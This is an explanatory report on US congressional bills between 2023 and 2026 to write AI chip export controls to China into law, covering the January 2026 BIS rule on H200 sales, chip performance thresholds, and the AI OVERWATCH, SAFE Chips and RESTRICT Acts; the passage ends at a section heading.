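# Bills in Congress on AI chip export controls, 2023 to 2026

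## How the United States controls AI chips, and what Congress can change

The United States restricts exports of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, especially to China. It does so mainly through Commerce Department regulations, which a president can tighten or relax without a vote in Congress. Between 2023 and 2026, members of both parties introduced bills to write some of those decisions into law. Some bills would forbid sales of the most powerful chips or let Congress review individual licenses. Others would give American buyers priority, regulate the rental of computing power, or require checks on where chips end up. In early December 2026, lawmakers were trying to attach several of these measures to the unfinished annual defense bill for fiscal 2027.

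### AI chips and export licenses

An AI chip is a processor that carries out a very large number of simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies first built to draw images, and the American firms Nvidia and AMD design the leading ones. AI developers use these chips for training, the long computation that produces a model from huge datasets, and for inference, which is running the finished model for its users (Khawam, 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). Large AI systems need many chips working together, so the number a country can buy matters as well as the speed of each one.

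American companies control the design of AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and US, Japanese and Dutch firms make the machines that chip factories need. Chinese manufacturers lag in design, but Khawam puts more weight on their inability to produce as many advanced chips as Chinese AI developers want. US export controls have an effect largely because of that shortage.

An export license is the government's permission for a particular export, and it may carry conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the export rules for goods with both civilian and military uses, decides license applications and penalizes violations. Its authority also covers re-exports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. A company that wants to ship a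 controlled chip to China applies to BIS, which reviews the application with other agencies.

The standard that reviewers apply often decides whether an exporter gets a license. They normally refuse applications under a presumption of denial, whereas case-by-case review requires them to weigh each application on its facts, though they may still refuse it. Changing the standard can therefore open or close a market without any change to the list of controlled goods.

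### What Congress delegated in 2018

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations. Congress has given much of that power to the executive branch, reasoning that agencies are better placed to make detailed and urgent decisions about particular goods. Khawam counts four comprehensive statutes on dual-use exports since 1949. The current one is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

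ECRA's central provision is that "the President shall control" exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction. The secretary of commerce does this on the president's behalf. A separate statement of policy lists the purposes of the controls, which include preserving US military superiority and keeping sensitive goods out of weapons programs and hostile military programs.

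Under the same statement, officials are to use export controls only after fully considering the effect on the US economy, and only to the extent necessary. They must keep evaluating whether the controls harm American technological leadership, which the statute ties to the competitiveness of US companies abroad. The statute also states that controls by one country alone are generally less effective when buyers can get the same items elsewhere. Supporters and opponents of chip sales to China can both cite this text. ECRA leaves the performance thresholds for AI chips and the standards of review to the executive branch.

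### How the rules measure a chip

Regulators need a number that separates an ordinary processor from a powerful one. The main one is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Chips process shorter numbers faster, so a chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers might perform 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying by the bit length makes the two figures comparable, because 1,000 × 16 and 2,000 × 8 both give a TPP of 16,000.

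A second measure relates that power to size:

Performance density = TPP ÷ relevant chip area in square millimeters

If the chip in the example has an area of 800 square millimeters, its performance density is 16,000 ÷ 800, or 20. If the manufacturer splits the design into four equal chips, each has a TPP of only 4,000, which is below a limit of, say, 4,800. Each chip's density is still 20, because its TPP and area have both fallen by three quarters. A rule that tests density as well as TPP covers these smaller chips, which a buyer could otherwise link together to replace the large one.

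Neither measure covers memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. A chip with modest TPP can still be useful for running AI models if its memory is fast. Newer rules and bills therefore set bandwidth limits too.

### The decisions that the bills answer

In October 2022, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created the first broad controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China. A year later, a second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), widened those controls and rewrote the control-list entry that defines TPP and performance density.

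Nvidia then designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market to fall below the new thresholds. The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed that decision about three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Congress did not vote on either decision.

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced a larger change. Nvidia could sell China its much more powerful H200, and AMD its comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) links the policy to a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, and to months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. In a BIS press release, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the agency, argued that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen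 the American technology ecosystem.

BIS put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) that the government at the same time raised tariffs on chips at the same performance thresholds. The two measures work together because the export rule requires testing in the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan has to enter the country before it can go to China.

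### The terms of the January 2026 rule

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000, its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it was on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The H200 and the MI325X qualify.

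The easier standard applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Shipments to them from third countries still face a presumption of denial, and so do exports to the foreign branches of Chinese companies. To get case-by-case review at all, an applicant has to supply certifications and supporting evidence on these points:

- The applicant must report the chip's technical specifications and the number of units it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States, and explain any change to the design since launch.
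- Supply in the United States must be sufficient. Exports may not delay any existing or new order from a US customer, and may not divert factory capacity that would otherwise serve US users with similar or better chips.
- The computing power that goes to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the computing power that the same product has delivered to customers in the United States.
- The chips may not serve military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons purposes. Parties that the rules bar from buying the chips may not use them over a network either.
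- The customer must describe the "know your customer" checks with which it will screen its own users, and the physical security of its site.
- The applicant must list any intended remote users in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus or Venezuela, or whose parent company has its headquarters there.
- A customer that rents out computing may not pass on the weights of a model trained on the chips (the learned numbers that make up the model) to users missing from the license, unless BIS agrees.
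- An independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment before it leaves. It may test a sample from each batch, but it must choose the sample itself and have no financial stake in the sale.

An application without these certifications, or a commitment to submit them before export, still faces a presumption of denial. BIS reviews a complete application on its merits but may still deny it. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year, since companies seldom apply when they expect a refusal.

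The 50% cap is cumulative rather than annual. BIS counts US shipments from the day the product first shipped to commercial customers in the United States to the day of the application. If a company has delivered 1 million units of one model to US customers, it may send up to 500,000 to China and Macau in total. Further US sales of that model raise the limit, but sales of a newer model do not. Khawam estimates the ceiling at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips.

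The conditions' protection depends on whether anyone can check compliance. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed before it leaves the country, but the customer's user list and screening procedures are harder to confirm because the customer supplies the information. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found serious verification problems, and Khawam relays their point that a buyer can redirect chips once they are inside China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the terms to Congress in February 2026, saying Nvidia "must live with" them.

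H200 sales to China began slowly. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14, 2026 that exports had been "minimal" so far, according to *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Reuters reported in November that Nvidia had then chosen to stop shipping these products, and that its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. The government still allowed H200 sales case by case as of December 4, 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

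### Why a rule changes faster than a statute

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, most federal agencies have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and wait before the final rule takes effect, and opponents can then challenge it in court. ECRA exempts export controls from the act's rulemaking requirements and judicial review provisions, so the January 2026 rule took effect the day it was published. The U.S. Code requires the president to notify two committees of Congress before a change and explain its intent, but the president does not need their consent.

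BIS has changed other recent rules as quickly, both tightening and loosening controls. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions on certain listed companies to their affiliates. It suspended that rule for a year in November 2025, and in November 2026 its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS announced new controls on remote access to advanced chips through data centers in third countries on November 15, 2026, and they were in force four days later.

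A president cannot repeal or amend a statute alone. Doing so takes a new act, which both chambers must pass and the president must sign, or which two-thirds of each chamber must support over a veto. This durability is the main attraction for supporters of the chip bills, but it also means a ban can outlast the conditions that justified it if Congress does not act. Khawam raises this objection against the AI OVERWATCH Act, the most far-reaching of the bills. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) partly addresses it. The bill would let BIS adjust the technical thresholds after at least 24 months, with the approval of other agencies and after consulting Congress.

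Critics of the bill also object that it intrudes on the president's authority over foreign affairs. But the president's power over these exports comes largely from statutes, so Congress can narrow it, and the precedents favor Congress. Under an earlier law, preserved in a note to the U.S. Code, exporters needed a license to send computers faster than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to certain countries if any one of five senior officials objected in writing. The president could later set a different threshold. In the defense bill for fiscal 1999, Congress moved control of commercial satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department, after concern about technology reaching China.

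### How a chip bill becomes law

Export control bills go to the Foreign Affairs Committee in the House and to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs in the Senate. ECRA also requires the president to notify these two committees about new rules. A committee can leave a bill without a vote, or amend it and send it to the floor. Both chambers then have to pass the same text.

Bills often wait in the Senate. After the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, the law firm Baker McKenzie doubted that the Senate would consider the bill important enough for floor time under regular order. The firm thought the Senate was more likely to take it up by unanimous consent, which avoids a long debate but which any senator can block.

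For this reason, sponsors try to add their provisions to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so a provision inside it does not need to be scheduled separately. A president would have to veto the whole bill to stop the provision. ECRA became law as part of the fiscal 2019 NDAA.

The House and the Senate each write their own version of the NDAA, and negotiators then settle on a final text. Negotiators can drop a measure that one chamber has already approved, as they did with the GAIN AI Act in 2025 after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House. By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version for fiscal 2027, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

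Leaders of the committees with jurisdiction over a measure have a say in whether it is added to the defense bill, so the position of Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs Senate Banking, was important. On December 3, 2026, he signaled support for a group of chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal, who draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes Scott's approval as the last one needed and names the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking machines. The table lists the main bills that deal with the chips themselves.

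| Bill | Number | Lead sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | H.R. 6875; S. 4456 | Rep. Brian Mast; Sens. Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren | Bar the most powerful chips from countries of concern and give Congress 30 days to review licenses for others |
| GAIN AI Act | Part of S. 2296, the Senate's NDAA for fiscal 2026 | Sen. Jim Banks | Make chipmakers serve US customers before buyers in countries of concern |
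| Remote Access Security Act | H.R. 2683 | Rep. Mike Lawler | Let BIS control remote access to chips, for example through cloud computing |
| Chip Security Act | H.R. 3447; S. 1705 | Rep. Bill Huizenga; Sen. Tom Cotton | Require location verification for exported AI chips |

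## Writing chip limits and license denials into law

Three of the bills would end the Bureau of Industry and Security's discretion over the most powerful chips by defining those chips in statute and requiring the agency to deny every license to sell them to China. The AI OVERWATCH Act would do this for chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation and would have Congress review licenses for weaker chips. The SAFE Chips Act and the RESTRICT Act would ban a wider range, including Nvidia's older H200.

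### The case for limits in statute

Supporters point to China's shortage of advanced chips. Khawam quotes Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, calling that shortage the central bottleneck keeping China from overtaking the United States in AI. The office of Senator Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican and the lead sponsor of the SAFE Chips Act, argues that China can fill the gap only by smuggling chips or buying them legally from the United States (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2025). On that view, each license gives China chips it could not get elsewhere. Representative Brian Mast, who sponsors the AI OVERWATCH Act, told his committee that the subject was the future of warfare, not video games, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

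Another argument for statutory limits is that security limits should not be traded away. Khawam describes this as the long-standing American position and sees the administration's 2025 reversals on the H20 and H200 as a departure from it. A president who can lift a limit without a vote can offer to lift it in trade talks, which gives the other side a reason to ask. Khawam thinks China acted on that incentive. After the H20 reversal, the Chinese government told companies not to buy the chip, and he suspects it was partly holding out for a better one. Under a statutory ban, the president could not make such an offer without going back to Congress. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats were still pressing Trump on the subject when he met Xi in September 2026.

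Durable rules could also help chip designers and allied governments. Designers work years ahead of a launch, so sudden reversals can upset their plans. With fixed limits, they would know early which products they could sell. The United States has worked with allies to keep chipmaking machines out of China, and those governments can more easily defend the lost sales at home if Washington does not relax its own limits in the next trade deal.

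Republican sponsors also argue, with the White House in mind, that the bill would only preserve what Trump has already decided. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group affiliated with the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, says the Senate bill would codify his prohibition on exporting Blackwell-class chips. The argument is fair for those chips but fits the rest of the bill less well, because the Senate text would also cancel licenses that BIS has granted for the H200 under the president's January 2026 policy.

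### Covered chips and restricted chips

Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren introduced the Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, S. 4456, with four colleagues on April 30, 2026. It would add a section to ECRA that sets rules for two categories of chip. Exporters would need a license to sell a covered chip to a country of concern, and BIS would have to notify Congress before granting one. BIS would have to deny every application for restricted chips, which are the most powerful of the covered chips.

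A chip counts as covered if it falls under the control-list entries for advanced chips and the computers that contain them, numbered 3A090 and 4A090, or if it is functionally equivalent to a product on those lists. It also counts if it meets any one of these tests:

- TPP of 4,800 or more
- TPP of 2,400 or more, with a performance density of at least 1.6
- TPP of 1,600 or more, with a performance density of at least 3.2
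- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips) of at least 1,100, or at least 1,700 for the two together

The density tests catch large chips that a manufacturer has split into pieces, and the bandwidth test catches chips that calculate slowly but move data fast. The bill leaves out ordinary central processors and any chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as those in gaming computers.

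A covered chip becomes a restricted chip in any of three ways:

- its TPP is 21,000 or more
- its TPP is 1,600 or more and its density is at least 21
- it first went on the market after January 1, 2026, and it meets any of the TPP or density tests for covered chips

The 21,000 TPP limit matches the ceiling in the January 2026 rule. The strongest chip that the administration had agreed to consider for sale, AMD's MI325X, is just under that limit, with a TPP of about 20,900 based on AMD's published figures.

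For newer chips, the TPP limit falls from 21,000 to 4,800, and is lower still for dense designs. This provision responds to the way Nvidia built the H20. If 21,000 were the only limit, a manufacturer could design a new chip with a TPP of 20,900 for the Chinese market and keep improving features the limit does not cover. The provision for new chips omits the bandwidth test, so Khawam goes slightly too far in concluding that companies could not design future chips around the rules. A company could launch a chip in 2027 with a TPP of 2,300, a density below 3.2 and extremely fast memory. The chip would count as covered, so Congress would hear of each license, but BIS could still approve the sale.

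### Sorting four Nvidia chips

The published specifications of Nvidia's chips show where the lines fall. Nvidia often advertises a speed that relies on sparsity, a technique for skipping zeros in a calculation, and that speed is twice the ordinary one. The export rules count the ordinary speed. For the H200, Nvidia's figures come to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity:

TPP of the H200 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

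The main die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, has an area of 814 square millimeters:

Performance density of the H200 = 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4

The table shows the same calculation for the H20, the B200 (a leading Blackwell chip) and a hypothetical new product with one of the B200's two dies. Nvidia has not published an exact area for the B200, so the figure of 800 square millimeters for each die is an assumption.

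| Chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Category under S. 4456 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Covered |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Covered |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | about 22.5 | 8,000 | Restricted |
| Half of a B200, launched after January 1, 2026 | 2,250 | 18,000 | about 22.5 | 4,000 | Restricted |

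The H20 falls just short of every processing test. Its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, and its density of 2.9 is too low for the test that starts at a TPP of 1,600. But its memory bandwidth is nearly three times the 1,400 limit, so the bandwidth test alone covers it, as Khawam thought it might.

The H200 is well over the 4,800 limit and under both higher limits, though its density comes close to 21. It was on sale long before 2026, so the stricter limit for new chips does not apply, and BIS could still license it after the notice to Congress. The B200 far exceeds 21,000, so BIS could not license it.

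Half of a B200 is the hardest case to classify. Its TPP of 18,000 is below the main threshold for restricted chips. Its density is above the limit of 21 on the assumed die area, but would fall below it if the die were larger than about 857 square millimeters. The bill would still block this chip whatever its exact size, because its launch date makes it a new chip, and any new chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is restricted.

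### Buyers abroad, existing licenses and the freeze

The license requirement depends on the buyer as well as the destination. It applies to any organization that is located or headquartered in a country of concern, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese internet company would therefore need a license for an H200 and could not get one for a B200. The requirement would not cover an independent Singapore company that buys the same chips and rents them to Chinese customers, but other bills address such rentals.

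The countries of concern are China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The secretary of state could add others from the list of countries under a US arms embargo. The bill would also bar general licenses, which let exporters ship to a whole class of buyers without separate applications.

The bill would end every existing license for a covered chip to these buyers on the day it became law, with no wind-down period for orders already placed. Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China by November 2026, so the immediate effect on its sales might be small, but the company could not resume shipments under the licenses it holds.

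BIS would then have to deny any new application for a covered chip within one business day. This freeze would last until 14 days after the Commerce Department sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy." In that document, the administration would have to estimate how many AI chips China can make and what Chinese developers could achieve with those alone, and judge whether China would slow its own chip program if it could buy American chips. Supporters and opponents of exports disagree on these points, and the freeze would hold up sales until the administration had put its evidence in writing.

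S. 4456 sets no deadline for the strategy. An administration that wanted to sell chips would have reason to finish it quickly. But an administration opposed to sales could keep the freeze in place indefinitely by never submitting it. Submission would also start a 24-month wait before BIS could change the thresholds.

Suppose the bill became law at the end of December 2026 and the strategy reached Congress on March 31, 2027. The freeze would end on April 14. An exporter could then apply for an H200 license, which BIS could approve in mid-May at the earliest, after the 30-day notice. The thresholds would stay fixed until March 31, 2029, more than two months after Trump's term ends.

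### How the ban became an 18-month measure

When Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) in December 2025, it had only the covered category and did not yet include a ban, so even a B200 could have gone to China if BIS made the required certifications and Congress did not object. That version named Venezuela as a country of concern, fixed its thresholds for 18 months after a national security strategy, and already contained the license termination and the freeze.

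Mast added the restricted category in January 2026, in a substitute text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee adopted without objection. Roll Call reported that he said it drew partly on technical assistance from the Trump administration. The change gained Democratic support. Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, had wanted to stop H200 sales too, but he welcomed a category that would at least block Blackwell chips.

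*Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026), a news report republished in January by the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, describes the amendment as a two-year prohibition. Khawam's account of the committee text suggests instead that the ban has no end date and that BIS may not change the thresholds for two years. S. 4456 works the same way. So does *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the version Mast offered in June 2026 as an addition to the House defense bill. Its thresholds are the same as those in S. 4456.

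The version for the Senate defense bill is milder. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a July 14 press release from Senator Jim Banks's office, says this version affirms the president's policy of prohibiting exports of the most advanced chips and extends it for 18 months. It also narrows what the Commerce Department must certify before approving weaker chips, bringing the list close to the conditions of the January rule. Banks's announcement was somewhat early. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a report on his own website the next day, said the bill was in a package of amendments that the managers of the defense bill planned to add, and that much about the Senate bill was still in flux.

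| Version | Ban on the most powerful chips | When BIS could change the thresholds | Existing licenses for covered chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 6875 as introduced, December 2025 | None | 18 months after the required strategy | Terminated, with a freeze on new ones |
| House committee text, January 2026 | No end date | 24 months after the strategy | Terminated, with a freeze on new ones |
| S. 4456, April 2026 | No end date | 24 months after the strategy | Terminated, with a freeze on new ones |
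| Senate defense bill version, July 2026, as Banks summarized it | 18 months | Not in the summary | Not in the summary |

By December 4, 2026, negotiators were close to releasing a final defense bill. Faisal, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, describes a ban on Blackwell-class chips for "at least 18 months," whereas Banks's phrase is "for 18 months." The difference could be large, because the ban might end automatically or might continue until BIS chose to change it.

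If the president signed the bill in late December 2026 and the ban lasted exactly 18 months, it would expire in June 2028, about seven months before he leaves office. Until then, he could not include Blackwell chips in a trade deal, which would address the supporters' most immediate concern. The ban would do little to provide the lasting rules they argue for, because it would bind only the current president, who already has this policy. S. 4456 would also bind his successor.

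### The SAFE Chips Act and the RESTRICT Act

Two other bills, the *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* and the *RESTRICT Act*, each cover a single category of chip and require denial of export licenses for it. Ricketts and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the SAFE Chips Act (S. 3374) with two more senators from each party on December 4, 2025, four days before Trump announced the H200 decision. Meeks introduced the RESTRICT Act (H.R. 6879) on December 18, the same day as Mast's bill.

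The SAFE Chips Act has the same TPP and density tests as the covered category in S. 4456, but its bandwidth limits are much higher, at 4,100 gigabytes per second for memory and 5,000 for memory and interconnect combined. These limits appear to be set just above the bandwidth of the H20, which has 4,000 for memory and 900 for its main interconnect, or 4,900 in total. Tom's Hardware's *Senators lobby for SAFE Chips Act* concludes that the H20 would remain the best Nvidia processor China could buy. However, the H20 also has a PCIe connection to the rest of the computer, at about 128 gigabytes per second, and the bill does not define interconnect bandwidth. If BIS counted that connection too, the chip would exceed the combined limit.

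The RESTRICT Act covers data center products that BIS classified under the advanced-chip entries on January 1, 2025, and anything functionally equivalent or substantially similar to them. Those entries covered the H200 on that date, but not the H20. For chips that did not yet exist, BIS would have to decide what counts as substantially similar. The bill contains no performance figures that could become obsolete, but it leaves the agency some of the discretion that the other bills try to remove.

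| | AI OVERWATCH Act (S. 4456) | SAFE Chips Act | RESTRICT Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | License possible after notice to Congress | Probably outside the ban | Probably outside the ban |
| H200 | License possible after notice to Congress | Denied | Denied |
| B200 | Denied | Denied | Denied |
| First date for changing the definition | 24 months after the strategy | 30 months after enactment | 24 months after enactment |
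| End date | None | None | Five years after enactment |
| Presidential waiver | None | None | None |

The two bills with wider bans would thus restrict the H20 less than the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would put each sale before Congress. Both bills also order BIS to deny license applications but do not mention licenses already granted, so a company with an approved H200 license could argue that it was free to complete its shipments.

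Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (2025) describes the Senate measure as a halt of at least 30 months. The ban would continue after that, but BIS would gain the power to raise the thresholds after a majority vote of an interagency committee and a briefing to Congress. If BIS raised them far enough, the ban would cover almost nothing.

### Whether fixed limits would age badly

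Khawam's main objection to a mandatory ban is that inertia can keep it in force after the reasons for it have gone. He contrasts it with the Arms Export Control Act, which requires the president to notify Congress of major weapons sales. He argues that the law has lasted 50 years partly because it prescribes a process and leaves the outcome open. He would prefer the same approach for the most powerful AI chips. A president who learned that Congress would object could then withdraw a sale quietly, and no one would need to repeal a statute when circumstances changed.

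Those who want a complete ban consider that process too weak, because Congress would have to override a veto to stop a determined president. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Khawam quotes, goes further and argues that no policy of selling AI chips to China can be permissive, enforceable and safe at once. Khawam concedes that his alternative depends on a president who accepts oversight as legitimate, and that the bill's drafters probably felt they could not count on one.

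The performance figures could become too strict over time. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, and its 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second give it a TPP of 4,992, just above the 4,800 limit. If that limit still applied in 2029, the most powerful new data center chip Nvidia could sell in China would be slower than one it had released nine years earlier. Supporters would welcome this as long as China could not make better chips itself. If Chinese factories caught up, the ban would cost American companies sales and deny China very little.

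The provision for new chips strengthens this effect. A chip with a TPP of 10,000 released in 2027 would automatically be denied a license, while the older H200, at 15,832, could still get one. The less powerful chip would face the stricter rule because the provision is meant to stop companies from designing products for the gap between the two lines. The category of chips open to review would also shrink over time, since no new product above the 4,800 line could enter it and manufacturers eventually stop making old ones.

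The figures may also become too lenient if engineers find ways to make chips more useful without raising TPP or density. S. 4456 would prevent BIS from changing the bill's technical parameters for the first 24 months, even to tighten them. This restriction would mainly prevent loosening, because BIS would keep its general power under ECRA to require and refuse licenses for other chips. BIS could also bring a new chip into the covered category by adding it to the control list, since the bill refers to the current list rather than the list on a fixed date.

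After the lock ends, BIS could change the parameters only if the change had no adverse effect on national security. It would also need a majority vote of the Operating Committee for Export Policy, an interagency body that handles license disputes, and it would have to consult Congress and update the strategy at least 30 days before the change took effect. Read strictly, the security test would rule out most relaxations, but BIS itself would apply it. A court challenge would be difficult because ECRA's exemption from judicial review would probably extend to a new section of the same law. The interagency vote is therefore a stronger check than the security test. The RESTRICT Act requires the same security test and consultation but no vote. The SAFE Chips Act requires a vote and a detailed briefing but no security test, and the Office of Senator Ricketts acknowledges that after 30 months the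 executive branch could update the parameters as it saw fit.

A sunset date addresses the complaint about inertia more completely, because the ban ends unless Congress acts to keep it. But buyers can wait for a date they know in advance, and negotiators can start to bargain over what happens after it. The RESTRICT Act's five-year ban would outlast the current presidency and span several generations of chips, so buyers would lose a lot by waiting. An 18-month ban covers little more than one product cycle, and a Chinese company could plausibly postpone a purchase for that long.

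None of the three bills gives the president a waiver. The Arms Export Control Act, by contrast, lets him skip its congressional review by certifying an emergency, and waive its ban on arms for state sponsors of terrorism if he finds a sale essential to national security. Khawam thinks leaving out a waiver is defensible because he can't imagine an emergency that would require sending advanced AI chips to China, Russia or Iran.

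Ordinary business is a harder case for the bills than an emergency. The bans apply to organizations located in China, including the local operations of foreign companies. If an American carmaker wanted a few B200s for its own engineering center in Shanghai, BIS would have to refuse, however good the security. S. 4456 exempts some trusted American companies from other license requirements, but the exemption doesn't cover chips going to China. Congress could add a narrow exception for such sites without reopening general sales to China. It would then have to decide who checks that the chips stay there and that only permitted staff use them, a difficulty critics also see in the January 2026 rule.

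## Giving Congress a review of each export license

The AI OVERWATCH Act would let BIS keep deciding licenses for chips below the level of an outright ban. The agency would have to send two congressional committees a file on each license it planned to approve, then wait at least 30 days. The bill's sponsors took this procedure from the Arms Export Control Act, under which Congress has reviewed major weapons sales since 1976. Some versions would also let Congress block a particular license through a joint resolution of disapproval. The Senate bill, S. 4456, requires only the notice.

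### The case for treating chips like weapons

Supporters of the bill point to the military uses of AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) lists command and control, surveillance, cyber operations, nuclear weapons development and autonomous weapons. Representative Keith Self, a cosponsor, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025) that the chips that train leading AI models can just as easily run military targeting. Supporters argue that if Congress reviews missile sales to friendly governments, it should also review sales of these chips to rivals. FDD Action (2026) describes the bill as applying the same oversight process to a new product.

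Supporters also point to the likely buyers. Mast told his committee that Nvidia wanted to sell millions of chips to "Chinese military companies like Alibaba and Tencent." Khawam notes that the Defense Department identifies Tencent as a Chinese military company. Egan and Sanders found that the most likely purchasers have documented relationships with China's military.

Unlike weapons, most AI chips are used for commercial work, so a rule written for missiles will also catch many harmless sales. But the bill concerns only countries that the United States treats as adversaries, while American arms go mainly to allies and partners, and that is a reason to scrutinize chip sales more closely. Chips are also harder to supervise after delivery, because a cloud company can rent the same chip to thousands of customers, while a missile battery normally stays with the army that bought it.

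ECRA already requires officials to notify Congress about a narrower set of licenses at least 30 days before issuing them. The requirement covers goods that could contribute significantly to the military potential of a country that the United States lists as a state sponsor of terrorism, such as Iran. China is not on that list, so BIS can license H200 exports to a Chinese buyer without telling Congress first.

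### The file that BIS would send

Suppose the bill has become law and its initial freeze on licenses has ended. An American exporter applies to BIS to sell 20,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai. BIS reviews the application with the State, Defense and Energy departments. If they refuse it, Congress receives no notice, because the bill requires notice only for licenses that BIS intends to approve.

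If they decide to approve it, BIS sends a file to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. S. 4456 and the amendment that Mast offered to the House defense bill in June 2026 call for the same contents. The file includes the application and the proposed license, with the number of chips, their technical specifications, the end user and every license condition. BIS must also make four certifications:

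- The sale has verifiable and enforceable safeguards to ensure that the buyer has not supported, does not support and will not support the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern, even indirectly.
- Approval will not harm the American defense industrial base, including US buyers' access to the same chips and to major components such as high-bandwidth memory.
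- Approval will not harm the technological leadership of the United States or its advantage over the buyer's country in total installed computing power.
- Approval will not harm US national security.

BIS has to attach the analysis behind each certification. It must also assess how the sale would affect American leadership in AI models, cloud services and chips, including global market share. The director of national intelligence can add an alternative assessment.

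BIS would find it difficult to make the military certification for a large Chinese company. The certification covers past conduct, so BIS could not truthfully sign it if the Shanghai company had ever run a surveillance system for a city police force. BIS must also certify that the US government has no information linking the buyer to such work, which is easier when the government has little intelligence on the buyer. For a country like China, whose laws oblige companies to assist security agencies, BIS must also explain how the license conditions address that obligation.

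The certification on computing power could rule out every sale if officials read it literally. If the United States has 100 units of installed computing power and China has 20, the American lead is 80 units, or five to one. After a sale of one unit to China, the lead is 79 units, or about 4.8 to one. Any sale reduces the lead unless it also increases computing power in the United States. BIS would probably reply that 20,000 chips are too few to matter, or that the revenue helps American companies expand. BIS could use the first argument to justify each of a hundred similar licenses, since the text doesn't require it to add them up.

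H.R. 6875, Mast's original bill, did not require a general certification on national security. But it was stricter on supply, because BIS would have had to certify that there was enough of every major component to meet all American demand. BIS could not have certified that during a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, and exports would have stopped. The milder version for the Senate defense bill has a narrower list, so the final law may require less than S. 4456 does.

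No outside body would check these statements before they reached Congress, and courts probably could not review them. An administration that favored a sale could sign them with little evidence. But it would have to give the committees its reasoning, and members could compare that reasoning with intelligence reports and question officials about it.

### Thirty days, a resolution and a veto

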